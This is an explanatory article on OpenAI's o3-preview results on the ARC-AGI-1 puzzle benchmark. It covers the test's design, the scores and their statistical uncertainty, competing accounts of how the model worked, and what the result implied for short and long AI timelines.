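# OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI: how one test result fitted both short and long AI timelines

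## The ARC-AGI test and what each side expected of it

ARC-AGI is a family of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. For five years large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, failed nearly all of its puzzles, although most people can solve a good share of them without practice. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed a new model, o3, that had scored 75.7% on the test, and 87.5% with far more computing power. That model, o3-preview, differs from the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, set up ARC Prize to run contests on the test.

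When o3's scores came out, people were already arguing about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI means AI that could massively speed up scientific research and development. People who expected transformative AI soon read the result as a breakthrough. Sceptics pointed to the cost of the computing power, OpenAI's use of published ARC puzzles in training, and a forthcoming harder version of the test. Both readings depended on beliefs about what the puzzles measure, and some of those beliefs were on record months or years before the result.

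### How a puzzle works

An ARC puzzle shows the solver about three pairs of small grids of coloured squares. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns an input grid into an output grid. The solver then receives one more input grid and has to draw its output. In one example from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), each input contains a red object some distance from a blue one, and in each output the red object has moved until it touches the blue one. The solver has to work out which object moves, in what direction and where it stops. In another example the answer is whichever object appears most often in the input, and in a third a diagonal line rebounds from a red obstacle.

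Grids range from a single square to 30 by 30, and each square is one of ten colours. The solver chooses the size of the output grid and the colour of every square, and one wrong square makes the answer wrong. Chollet's original rules allowed three attempts at each test grid. The 2024 contest allowed two, which is now the usual number. ARC Prize (2025) says this is because some puzzles are ambiguous enough to need a second guess. A system's score is the share of puzzles it solves.

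The puzzles contain no words and no pictures of real things. The only prior knowledge needed to solve them is what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, counting, goals and simple geometry that people have from birth or pick up as small children. Almost every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the solution to one should help little with another.

ARC-AGI-1 has four sets of puzzles. In 2024 they stood as follows.

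| Set | Puzzles | Who can see them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training set | 400 | Anyone | Teaching a system the basic concepts; the easiest set |
| Public evaluation set | 400 | Anyone | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private set | 100 | ARC Prize, and possibly companies whose models take the test | Scoring commercial models |
| Private set | 100 | The organisers | Scoring contest entries, which run offline |

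The secrecy matters because the public puzzles and their answers are on GitHub, a code-sharing site that AI companies use as a source of training data. A model may therefore have been trained on both. Testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to its owner's servers, so ARC Prize created the semi-private set in 2024 to avoid sending the private set to those companies.

The organisers wanted the three evaluation sets to be equally hard, but they were not. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that when ARC Prize reran the program that had won a 2020 contest, it solved 39% of the public evaluation set and 17% of the semi-private set. Contamination, overfitting, small samples and differences in difficulty could each explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, scores on different sets are not directly comparable.

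In his 2019 rules, Chollet assumed that every test-taker would have access to the whole training set. He described it as practice material for developers and a possible way to familiarise an algorithm with core knowledge. He did not expect practice on it to raise human scores. In March 2025, after the o3-preview result, ARC Prize compared working on the training set to learning the symbols of school mathematics, and working on the evaluation sets to solving algebra with those symbols.

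### Skill and intelligence

Chollet designed the test to accompany a definition of intelligence. Most AI benchmarks measure skill, such as how well a program plays chess. He argued that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can give a program as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game, which shows an ability to learn other things too. A chess program can play well without that ability, and its skill may reflect the intelligence of its programmers.

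Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. The measure is relative to a range of tasks, and it gives more credit for tasks that differ more from what the system has already met. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. In his formal version, the system produces a "skill program" for each task, and he attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the process that made it. *PotARCin* (2026) applies this to an ARC puzzle by treating the demonstration pairs as the experience and the rule inferred from them as the skill.

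Efficiency here concerns information. The 2019 paper treats the amount of computation as one of several optional refinements, alongside time, energy and risk. By mid-2024 ARC Prize was putting more emphasis on computation. It defended the compute limits in its contest by saying that efficiency is an important part of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human breadth), and added that without limits a brute-force search through simple programs could solve the puzzles. Someone who objected to the cost of o3-preview in December 2024 could therefore cite an earlier published statement, though not the core of Chollet's definition.

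In 2019 Chollet suggested that a program able to solve ARC at human level could learn a wide range of tasks that normally require human reasoning from just a handful of demonstrations. He called this claim highly speculative. He also acknowledged that nobody had established the test's validity, meaning whether scores predict performance on anything else, and that overlap among the puzzles might allow shortcuts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related concern that the definition is tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that it may lead to a test of little more than aptitude for those puzzles.

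### Scores before o3

Ordinary language models made almost no progress for years, going from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) to teach its o1 models, the first of which came out in September 2024, to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the early version, o1-preview, scored 18% on the semi-private set and 21% on the public evaluation set. A list by Knoop, which Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* reproduced on the day of the o3 announcement, gives 32% for the full o1 at its high setting and about 50% for o1 Pro, a more expensive version.

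Specialised contest programs had done better than this for most of the period. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private set by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The prize-winning entry in the 2024 contest scored 53.5% using test-time training, which retrains a model on each new puzzle's demonstration pairs before the model answers. ARC Prize said in December 2024 that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could score 81% on the private set.

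The size of o3-preview's jump therefore depends on the comparison. The jump was very large compared with GPT-4o, but only about 22 points compared with the prize-winning entry of 2024, using o3-preview's score in the cheaper of its two tests. That entry was scored on a different set of puzzles, and OpenAI had presented o3-preview as a general model.

### The two camps

eggsyntax (2024), in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, set the opposing views side by side. For the short-timeline camp, people who expect transformative AI within roughly a decade, the example was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* that AI able to do the job of an AI researcher was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, mostly through further scaling: bigger models, more data, more computing power. For the other side the example was Chollet, who held that LLMs match new problems against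 a vast store of old ones and that no amount of scaling would give them the ability to handle real novelty.

The long-timeline camp is a loose grouping of people who expect transformative AI much later, or only after new ideas. A March 2025 survey of 475 AI experts by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, cited in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. However, a person can hold this view about method and still expect the missing ideas to be found soon.

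ARC mattered to both camps because it seemed to isolate the question they disagreed on, which was whether LLMs can reason about unfamiliar problems. As eggsyntax argued, if they cannot, and neither scale nor added tools can fix this, then dangerous AGI is at least one major breakthrough away. If they can, a forecast like Aschenbrenner's becomes much more plausible.

Neither view, though, predicts a puzzle score by itself. Suppose a woman believes her neighbours are away on holiday, so she expects their windows to be dark. If a lamp comes on that evening, she can conclude that they are at home, or she can keep her belief and suppose that the lamp is on a timer. Her prediction also depended on a second belief, that only a person would switch on that lamp. A belief like this, which connects a main view to a particular observation, is called an auxiliary assumption. Giving it up may be reasonable,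 since lamps do have timers, but the timer is a more convincing explanation if she mentioned it before the lamp came on.

The usual auxiliary assumption about ARC is that it measures general ability. Sceptics relied on this assumption when they took low scores as proof that LLMs cannot reason, as did optimists who took a high score as a step towards AGI. Other assumptions concern what a system may see in training and how much computing power it may use. It therefore matters who had stated which assumptions before December 2024.

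### What people had committed to by December 2024

On 11 June 2024, the day the prize contest opened, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, an interview with the contest's two founders. Patel asked whether a score of 80% by the biggest model a year later would mean that LLMs were on track for AGI. Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical" that it would happen. If it did, he said, one would have to look at "how this was achieved", because a model trained on millions or billions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memory. When Patel returned to the question later, Chollet answered, "Quite possibly, yes", but added that he wanted to see the score from a model whose training had not tried to anticipate the test.

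He thought it was legitimate to give an LLM a tool for running code, and to do some training to convey core knowledge, though this should not take tens of millions of puzzles. He considered it cheating to generate puzzles in bulk until some overlapped with the test. A solution without such tricks would probably not be AGI, in his view, but it would be a huge milestone on the way. He also conceded that ARC had flaws, including redundant puzzles, and said that he hoped to release a second version later that year. He said this six months before o3-preview's scores came out, so the plan for a harder successor was not a reaction to them.

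One exchange in the interview comes close to a forecast of o1. Patel reported that his friends in the field, who expected AGI within a couple of years, agreed that scaling alone was not enough. They thought developers would also add deliberate reasoning, using reinforcement learning to reward chains of reasoning that led to correct results, and that this would be relatively straightforward. Chollet replied that adding reasoning was the hard part and scaling up memory was the easy part. OpenAI released o1-preview three months later, which suggests that Patel's friends were closer to being right, at least on timing.

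In the same conversation in June, Knoop said the first team to reach 85% would win $500,000. Entries had to run without internet access on a single, rather old graphics processor and finish 100 puzzles within 12 hours, or about seven minutes each. He did not expect a winner that year and guessed that ARC would take "years to solve". He also said that if someone got above 50% with a closed commercial model, the organisers might respond by raising the compute limit.

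The 85% threshold had a weak basis. Chollet and Knoop presented it as about the average human score, but the figure came from online workers who had attempted the easier training set. Greenblatt (2024) pointed this out within a week in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* and guessed that the same workers would score perhaps 70% on the evaluation puzzles. His guess was closer. ARC Prize later reported that a human panel averaged 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, so a program scoring 85% would have been well above the typical person.

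Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out to show that existing LLMs could do far better on ARC than their reputation suggested. For each puzzle, he gave GPT-4o the grids as images and text, along with worked examples of careful reasoning, and had it write about 5,000 short Python programs, each a guess at the hidden rule. His software ran the programs on the demonstration pairs, picked the 12 most promising and had GPT-4o write about 3,000 corrected versions. It then chose its answers by majority vote among the programs that reproduced every demonstration. The method solved 50% of a sample of 100 puzzles from the public evaluation set. ARC Prize checked it and recorded 42% on the full public evaluation set and 43% on the semi-private set. GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored 9% and 5% respectively.

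Each doubling of the number of programs per puzzle raised the share of puzzles solved by about three percentage points. Greenblatt estimated that his method would need around two million programs per puzzle to reach 70%.

Greenblatt argued from this that three claims cannot all be true: that scoring 50% takes at least a little learning on each puzzle, that picking the best of a few thousand programs is not itself learning, and that LLMs never learn while in use. He rejected the third. Participants in the discussion under the post quoted Chollet's response that an LLM combined with a code interpreter is a hybrid of neural network and symbolic program search. Chollet had already said in the interview that the winning approach would merge the two. Greenblatt objected that if any use of Python makes a system a hybrid, the claim that hybrids are necessary has little content. Another participant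 disagreed, saying that a high score from an LLM that takes the puzzle as a prompt and returns the answer directly would refute the claim.

Greenblatt's post also contains forecasts, and eggsyntax added others on 24 June. "Typical workers" in the table are online workers without special training.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Three top engineers who may fine-tune GPT-4o, with a year and $10 million of computing power, could beat typical workers at under $100 per puzzle | 70% |
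| Greenblatt | The same team could reach 85% | 35% |
| Greenblatt | A next-generation LLM with much better vision, run with his method, would beat typical workers | 60% |
| Greenblatt | The same system would reach 85% | 30% |
| eggsyntax | LLMs on their own reach 85% before hybrids like Greenblatt's do | 10% |
| eggsyntax | A next-generation LLM (GPT-5, Claude 4) with Python and up to 10,000 calls per puzzle can reach 85% | 60% |
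| eggsyntax | The generation after that can do so | 75% |

Most of these forecasts depend on a particular set-up, usually one in which the model writes programs, and only the first two include a timeframe. Still, they show that two people who took LLMs seriously thought a score of 85% was a real possibility within a model generation, while Knoop was talking about years.

Greenblatt expected ARC to be one more benchmark that "just gets solved by scale", but he also wrote that it "probably isn't a good benchmark for evaluating progress towards TAI" (transformative AI), because special effort could raise the score a great deal without helping on realistic tasks. A reader who accepted both statements in June had little reason to shorten their timeline when a high score came in December. Contrary to the contest rules on cost, Greenblatt argued that an approach that costs ten times as much as human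 labour is worth watching, because it will probably cost far less within a few years.

ARC Prize set out its position on 13 September 2024, after testing o1-preview. It argued that no single score describes a model that can use more or less computing power on a question, and that comparisons must include efficiency. ARC Prize also claimed that brute force without AI could solve at least half of ARC-AGI-1, but that beating the test this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. It granted that long chains of reasoning help a model adapt to novelty, but expected systems like o1 to keep struggling with problems that require "synthesizing brand new reasoning on the fly", the ability ARC-AGI-1 was meant to test.

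## The December 2024 test of o3-preview

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, in a live stream that ended twelve days of product announcements. The stream, titled "Early evals for OpenAI o3", began at 10am San Francisco time, according to Willison's *Live blog* (2024). ARC Prize presented o3's ARC-AGI scores in person alongside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Mark Chen, its senior vice-president of research. OpenAI had invited ARC Prize to take part, according to the latter's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Only safety researchers could apply for access to the model, and OpenAI had not confirmed a release date, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'* (2024).

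### How ARC Prize ran the test

ARC Prize held the puzzles, ran the model on them and published the scores. OpenAI supplied the model and the prompt and chose the settings, which included two levels of computing power. The low-compute run used 6 samples, or complete attempts, per puzzle, and the high-compute run used 1,024. ARC Prize's table labels the runs by efficiency, so the low-compute run appears there as "high efficiency".

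Each run covered the 100 puzzles in the semi-private set and the 400 in the public evaluation set. ARC Prize used the semi-private set to check for overfitting because commercial models cannot be tested on the private set, which is kept offline. The semi-private set is a weaker check because ARC Prize had already sent its puzzles, without their answers, to other commercial models. The contest's technical report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), acknowledges a risk of leakage.

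The model received each puzzle as text, with a digit for every coloured square. The one-line instruction was to find the common rule that maps an input grid to an output grid. Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 oh my* quotes Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, whose first reaction to the prompt was "That's it?" It also quotes Brandon McKinzie of OpenAI, who said he had written down a format that looked clean and then used it. Greenblatt had used far more elaborate prompting to get 43% with GPT-4o, so prompting does not explain why o3-preview did so much better.

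### The four scores and their margins of error

The margins of error and tokens per sample in this table are calculated from ARC Prize's other figures. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process and generate.

| Set | Run | Samples per puzzle | Score | 95% margin of error | Total tokens | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 puzzles) | Low-compute | 6 | 75.7% | ±8.4 points | 33.5 million | 56,000 |
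| Semi-private (100 puzzles) | High-compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | ±6.5 points | 5.7 billion | 56,000 |
| Public evaluation (400 puzzles) | Low-compute | 6 | 82.8% | ±3.7 points | 111 million | 46,000 |
| Public evaluation (400 puzzles) | High-compute | 1,024 | 91.5% | ±2.7 points | 9.5 billion | 23,000 |

The score of 75.7% on 100 puzzles includes partial credit. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who had helped build a related test called ConceptARC, explained in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) that fractional scores arise because some puzzles have more than one test grid. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes the scoring rule for ARC-AGI-2, which gives a solver half a point for getting one of two test grids right. The same rule would account for the fractional scores here.

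The margins of error exist because the 100 puzzles are a small sample of those Chollet could have written in the same style. If a system would solve a proportion *p* of all such puzzles, its score on *n* of them has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the low-compute run on the semi-private set, this is √(0.757 × 0.243/100), or 4.3 percentage points. The 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, from 67% to 84%. For the high-compute run, the range is 81% to 94%.

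That range includes 85%, the contest's threshold, so the test could not establish that o3-preview would pass 85% on a fresh set of puzzles. Mitchell argued that 100 puzzles are too few for strong conclusions and asked for a larger private set. Her objection is reasonable for the threshold but much weaker for the jump over earlier models, because even the bottom of the low-compute range is more than twice the 32% that Knoop had listed for the full o1.

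The gain from extra computing power also looks real. The semi-private score rose by 11.8 points, a little over two standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. Both runs used the same puzzles, so an unusually easy or hard selection would have affected them alike, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The public score rose too, by 8.7 points.

o3-preview did somewhat better on the public puzzles than on the semi-private ones, by 7.1 points in the low-compute run and 4.0 in the high-compute run. Chance could produce either gap. The 2020 contest winner had lost 22 points between the same two sets. These scores therefore give little sign that o3-preview had merely memorised the public evaluation puzzles, although a semi-private set of 100 cannot rule out a benefit of a few points.

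### More attempts, not longer ones

In the low-compute run on the semi-private set, o3-preview made 600 attempts (six at each of 100 puzzles) and used 33.5 million tokens, or about 55,800 per attempt. In the high-compute run it made 102,400 attempts and used 5.7 billion tokens, or about 55,700 per attempt. ARC Prize estimated that the high-compute run used 172 times as much computing power, and nearly all of the increase went into making more attempts rather than thinking longer in each one.

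Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens, which is some 42,000 words at the usual rate of about three English words to four tokens, or the length of a short novel. The high-compute run used about 57 million tokens per puzzle, but the time per puzzle rose only from 1.3 minutes in the low-compute run to 13.8, which suggests that many of the attempts ran in parallel.

The public evaluation figures do not fit this pattern. The totals imply about 46,000 tokens per sample for the low-compute run but only 23,000 for the high-compute run, and ARC Prize's report does not explain the difference. The high-compute run may have used 512 samples per puzzle on this set, half the listed number, which would bring both runs to about 46,000. This is an inference, and the table may contain a different error.

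Going from 6 samples to 1,024 takes about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added roughly 1.6 points on average on the semi-private set. Greenblatt's method had gained about three points per doubling, but it started from a lower score and had more puzzles left to solve. Six samples were enough for o3-preview to solve three-quarters of the puzzles, so most of its score did not depend on using 1,024.

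### Chollet's account of how o3 works

Chollet published an explanation of the result on the day of the announcement. He argued that LLMs store millions of small programs absorbed from human writing, and that a prompt retrieves one for the model to apply. A new problem, he said, needs a new program assembled from existing parts. In his view, o3 could assemble such programs and the GPT models could not.

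On this account, the new program is a chain of thought, the written steps by which the model reasons towards an answer. The model writes the steps and carries them out. To find a good chain, it generates possible steps, and a second model, called an evaluator, rates how promising they are. The system then pursues the better lines and backs out of the worse ones. Chollet compared this to the tree search in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which looks ahead through branching sequences of moves and concentrates on those that seem strongest. He wrote that outsiders could "only speculate" about the specifics, and he called the evaluator a presumption.

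On this reading, o3 was an example of program search guided by a neural network, an approach Chollet had long argued for. He noted two differences, however. A computer can test an ordinary program by running it on a puzzle's demonstration pairs, but only another model can judge a chain of reasoning in English, and that judgement may fail on unfamiliar problems. He also believed that o3 depended on chains of reasoning written and labelled by people, while AlphaZero could learn a game by playing against itself.

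Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disputed the search account in Interconnects the same day. He thought o3 could be a single language model that writes its answer from start to finish, trained by the same method as o1 on a larger scale. People had inferred a search partly from the price. Dividing the estimated cost of a puzzle by the price of o1's output gave about 80 million tokens per answer, far more than a model could write in one stretch. Lambert pointed out that 1,024 separate attempts account for the total without a tree search. OpenAI had already published o1 results that took the most common answer among 64 samples, and he assumed that o3's final answer was chosen the same way. He knew of no evidence for tree search beyond hearsay.

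OpenAI's few statements support Lambert more than Chollet. The forum thread *o3* (2024) quotes the company as saying that o3 was "powered by further scaling up RL [reinforcement learning] beyond o1". Lambert reported that OpenAI employees described o3 as just a model trained this way. One participant in the thread first argued that o3 must build a tree of reasoning, because a single chain could not cost thousands of dollars. He revised this view after hearing rumours that the system wrote a thousand separate chains and returned the most frequent answer.

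ARC Prize moved closer to this view of the samples in June 2025. Its *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* described running a model many times in parallel and combining the results by voting or consensus, and gave the sample setting in the o3-preview test as an example. It added that nobody outside the laboratories could be sure which other methods each system used. Voting is thus the better-supported explanation of the 1,024 samples, but what happened within each one remains uncertain.

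The two accounts divide the credit differently between the model and the method of selecting its answers. Suppose 20% of the samples for a puzzle contain the correct grid, and the wrong answers are nearly all different. In six samples, the correct grid will appear at least twice only about a third of the time, so a vote will often miss it. In 1,024 samples, it will appear about 200 times and win easily. But if two wrong grids each appear more often than the correct one, extra samples make failure more likely, even with two guesses allowed. Voting can only select an answer that the model already tends to give. A good evaluator could pick out a correct answer that appeared once in a thousand attempts, and much of the credit would then belong to the selection method.

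Some later writers treated Chollet's speculation as fact. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, argued that o3 solved the puzzles by "massive trialling" of combinations of known operations, and quoted Chollet's account of a search through an enormous number of paths to describe the mechanism. They concluded that this method could not lead to AGI, because in most real situations nobody can test thousands of solutions before acting.

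Their general point about ARC puzzles is sound, since a solver can check a proposed rule against the demonstration pairs before answering. But it describes o3-preview's low-compute run poorly. ARC Prize had earlier estimated that brute force would need more than 100 million programs per puzzle. The model wrote about 335,000 tokens per puzzle in that run, enough for thousands of short guesses at the rule but far fewer than 100 million, so it must have been choosing its guesses well. Mitchell had at first called the method brute force but withdrew the term for a similar reason. She preferred "heuristic search", in which a trained network steers the system towards promising options.

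### The puzzles o3-preview failed

The high-compute run solved 366 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles and failed 34 (8.5%). ARC Prize considered the failed puzzles straightforward for people. It published the results, the attempts and the prompt, and asked outsiders to work out what the failures had in common. Willison described one failed puzzle, whose answer he saw at once. The grid contains single blue squares and some rectangles, and the solver has to draw lines between the blue squares and turn blue any rectangle that a line crosses.

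Mikel Bober-Irizar, an AI researcher, analysed the results within days in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (2024). He sorted the puzzles by the total number of squares in their demonstration grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles and badly on those with more than about 512 squares. For o3-preview, the limit was around 4,096. Most ARC puzzles have about 1,024 squares, so a model whose limit rises past that size suddenly solves many more of them.

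Larger puzzles do not seem to need more reasoning, judging by how people did on them. In an earlier study, about ten online workers tried each puzzle, and their success did not depend on grid size. o3-preview beat the average worker on small puzzles but did worse on the largest ones.

Bober-Irizar blamed the text format. A person sees a grid at a glance, but a language model receives it as a single line of digits, in which two vertically adjacent squares may be 60 tokens apart. To answer, the model may have to write up to 1,800 tokens without misplacing one. In several failed attempts, o3-preview had clearly found the right idea but skipped a row or drew a grid of the wrong size.

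He tested the idea by doubling every row and column of a puzzle, which makes it four times as large and leaves the rule almost unchanged. He had no access to o3, so he used o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. ARC Prize had recorded 57 puzzles as solved by o1-mini, and when Bober-Irizar retested it on those, it solved 39 (68%) at the first try. It solved only 8 of the enlarged versions of those 39 (21%). Luck accounts for little of this drop, because o1-mini had repeated its successes much more often when the puzzles were unchanged.

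This is good evidence that grid size held back the earlier models. The evidence for o3-preview is indirect, since it comes from the pattern of failures and the visible slips. If Bober-Irizar is right, ARC-AGI-1 had understated how well earlier LLMs could reason and overstated o3's advance over them. He left open whether the test or the models were at fault, since a general intelligence ought to cope with an awkward format. A year later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued similarly in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that perception is a bottleneck on ARC-style puzzles for models that take images as input.

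Drori, Longhitano and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning*, ran 16 models and methods other than o3-preview on the public evaluation set. Together, these solved 9 of the 34 puzzles that o3-preview had failed. This was a best case, because a puzzle counted as solved if any one of the 16 got it right. People had done better. In the study of online workers, all but five of the 400 puzzles were solved by at least one person, so the same was true of at least 29 of the 34.

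### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI did not describe the model's size or design. Lambert could not tell whether it used a new, larger base model (the LLM that a company trains on general text before teaching it to reason). If it did, ordinary scaling would explain part of the jump. ARC Prize's report does not include the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons within each attempt.

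OpenAI also did not publish the rule for combining 6 or 1,024 samples into the two permitted guesses. Majority voting is the most likely method, but outsiders inferred this from o1 and the form of the test. OpenAI's only statement about training was that it had used 75% of the public training set, and ARC Prize did not test a version without that training.

Outsiders could not fill these gaps by repeating the test on the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025. According to ARC Prize, o3-preview handled only text, while the released o3 also accepted images, and OpenAI did not offer customers as much computing power as it had provided for the December test.

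## Reading the scores as a breakthrough

Almost everyone who commented on o3-preview in the first days thought the result mattered, including people who had long doubted language models. People with short timelines concluded that AI would keep improving quickly, perhaps faster than before. Chollet and Knoop also called it a breakthrough, but they thought it showed that the industry's main strategy of the previous five years had failed.

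### Reactions in the first weeks

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected many early reactions in *o3 oh my*, published on 30 December 2024. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called o3 a breakthrough and a "step function improvement" on the company's hardest benchmarks. Noam Brown, a researcher there, pointed out that OpenAI had announced o1 only three months earlier and wrote that "we have every reason to believe this trajectory will continue". Both men knew more about the model than outsiders did, but they worked for the company that was going to sell it.

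Brown nonetheless thought that people were reading too much into ARC-AGI. He wrote that researchers had often said a benchmark would require superintelligence, then found the model that beat it underwhelming. He was more excited about FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished maths problems from the research group Epoch AI. The table shows o3's results on that test and three others that OpenAI reported the same day. The AIME and GPQA figures come from Willison's record of the live stream.

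| Test | Content | Earlier score | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths for school students | 83.3% (o1) | 96.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 78.0% (o1) | 87.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real problems in open-source software | 48.9% (o1) | 71.7% |
| FrontierMath | Maths from olympiad to research level | 2% (best earlier model) | 25.2% |

The FrontierMath score surprised people who had made forecasts about it. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI had expected the best model to reach 25% at the end of 2025, a year later than o3 did. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, had also expected it to take more than a year, according to the Obsolete newsletter's *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, published on the day of the announcement.

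The score was less impressive than it first looked. A quarter of the problems were at olympiad or undergraduate level, and the mathematician Terence Tao was referring only to the hardest ones when he predicted that they would "resist AIs for several years at least". OpenAI's chart also had a second bar for o3, at about 8%, which the company did not explain. Some participants in the forum thread *o3* thought this was the fairer figure to compare with the earlier 2%. Others suspected o3 had solved only the easy quarter, but Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI reported that it had solved problems at all three levels of difficulty.

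Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Reflections* in January that the company was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim for superintelligence. According to TIME, OpenAI has historically defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. That is a far higher bar than solving puzzles. The essay is evidence of Altman's confidence, but it mentions neither o3 nor ARC-AGI and makes no argument from the ARC score. It does say that OpenAI had moved to a "next paradigm" of models capable of complex reasoning, which Fast Company Middle East took to mean o1 and o3. By 20 January Altman was telling people to lower their expectations, after rumours spread on X that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, according to Nolan's *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations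 as rumors swirl* (2025).

The closest thing to an official assessment came from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired the group of 96 experts behind the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), with advisers nominated by 30 governments. The group had finished writing on 5 December 2024, before the o3 results, so Bengio added a note about them. He wrote that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought such a result on ARC-AGI out of reach, and he took it as evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". He added that there was no public information about what the model could do in the real world, particularly on open-ended tasks, and that nobody could yet confirm or rule out major new risks. Bengio was not selling the model, so his surprise is better evidence that the result was unexpected than OpenAI's enthusiasm is.

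### The steps from the score to fast progress

No single author made the whole argument for short timelines, but its parts appear in posts from those weeks. Each part depends on an additional assumption.

| Claim | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|
| A test built to resist memorisation has fallen | Solving its puzzles takes an ability that is useful elsewhere |
| The jump from o1 took only months | The dates of the announcements reflect the pace of the research |
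| OpenAI can repeat the training method | Developers can find enough new problems whose answers a computer can check |
| Costs will fall | o3's running costs will follow the pattern of earlier models |
| Progress towards transformative AI will therefore be fast | Gains on checkable tasks carry over to other work, or at least to AI research |

The economist Robin Hanson questioned the importance of any one test. He wrote that AI systems had already reached human level on dozens of measures and might do so on dozens more before AGI arrived. Mowshowitz replied that ARC, unlike most of those tests, had been designed to be hard to pass without general intelligence.

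A participant in *o3* gave a reason why ARC might still be a special case. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by examining 200 million moves per second, but the same approach failed at Go, where the possibilities multiply much faster. Small coloured grids may be more like chess, while in science or everyday life the possibilities may multiply even faster than in Go. If so, a system could do well on ARC by trying many ideas and still fail at open-ended problems. The participant accepted that o3 was a big advance and disputed only that it showed transformative AI was close.

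After reading Bober-Irizar's analysis of grid sizes, Mowshowitz himself suggested that o3 might have done well mostly because it could hold a whole puzzle "in its head", which would be a smaller general leap. The ARC score alone is therefore weak support for the argument, but the argument is stronger because o3 also improved on benchmarks that have nothing to do with grids.

The two sides were closer on costs than the later dispute suggests. Nat McAleese of OpenAI expected the price of tokens to fall. Chollet told readers of ARC Prize to plan for o3's abilities to become competitive with human work "within a fairly short timeline". Bengio pointed to R1, a cheaper reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Some participants in the forum thread were more cautious, and one noted that neither GPT-4 nor AlphaZero had become a thousand times cheaper within five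 months. But the argument does not depend on so steep a fall, and by June 2025 ARC Prize listed models that scored around 60% on ARC-AGI-1 for well under a dollar a puzzle.

### Was it really three months?

Jason Wei, another OpenAI researcher, made the most direct claim about speed. He wrote that progress from o1 to o3 had taken three months, while models improved by pre-training (the initial training on huge amounts of text) had come out every one to two years. OpenAI announced o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and o3 on 20 December, 99 days later.

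However, the two dates mark different stages of development. OpenAI announced o1-preview after safety testing it and making it ready for customers, but announced o3 before safety testing began. Allowing for this, Mowshowitz put the real gap at four to five months. A participant in the thread also called the three-month claim misleading, because some version of o1 had probably existed for about a year. Rumours of a reasoning system at OpenAI, under the names Q* and later Strawberry, had circulated since November 2023. Outsiders could not check any of these dates against OpenAI's records.

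The estimated speed-up depends on the starting point. If a new generation took three months, development had become four to eight times faster than under pre-training. Mowshowitz's estimate gives a factor of about two to six, and counting the 13 months from the first rumours gives little or no speed-up. The 13-month count probably understates the speed-up, because the 2023 prototype was presumably weaker than o1-preview, so the longer period covers a larger gain. Another participant defended counting from one announcement to the next, arguing that a laboratory is always working on its next model. The safest conclusion is that progress was fast, but that the three-month count gives the highest estimate of its speed.

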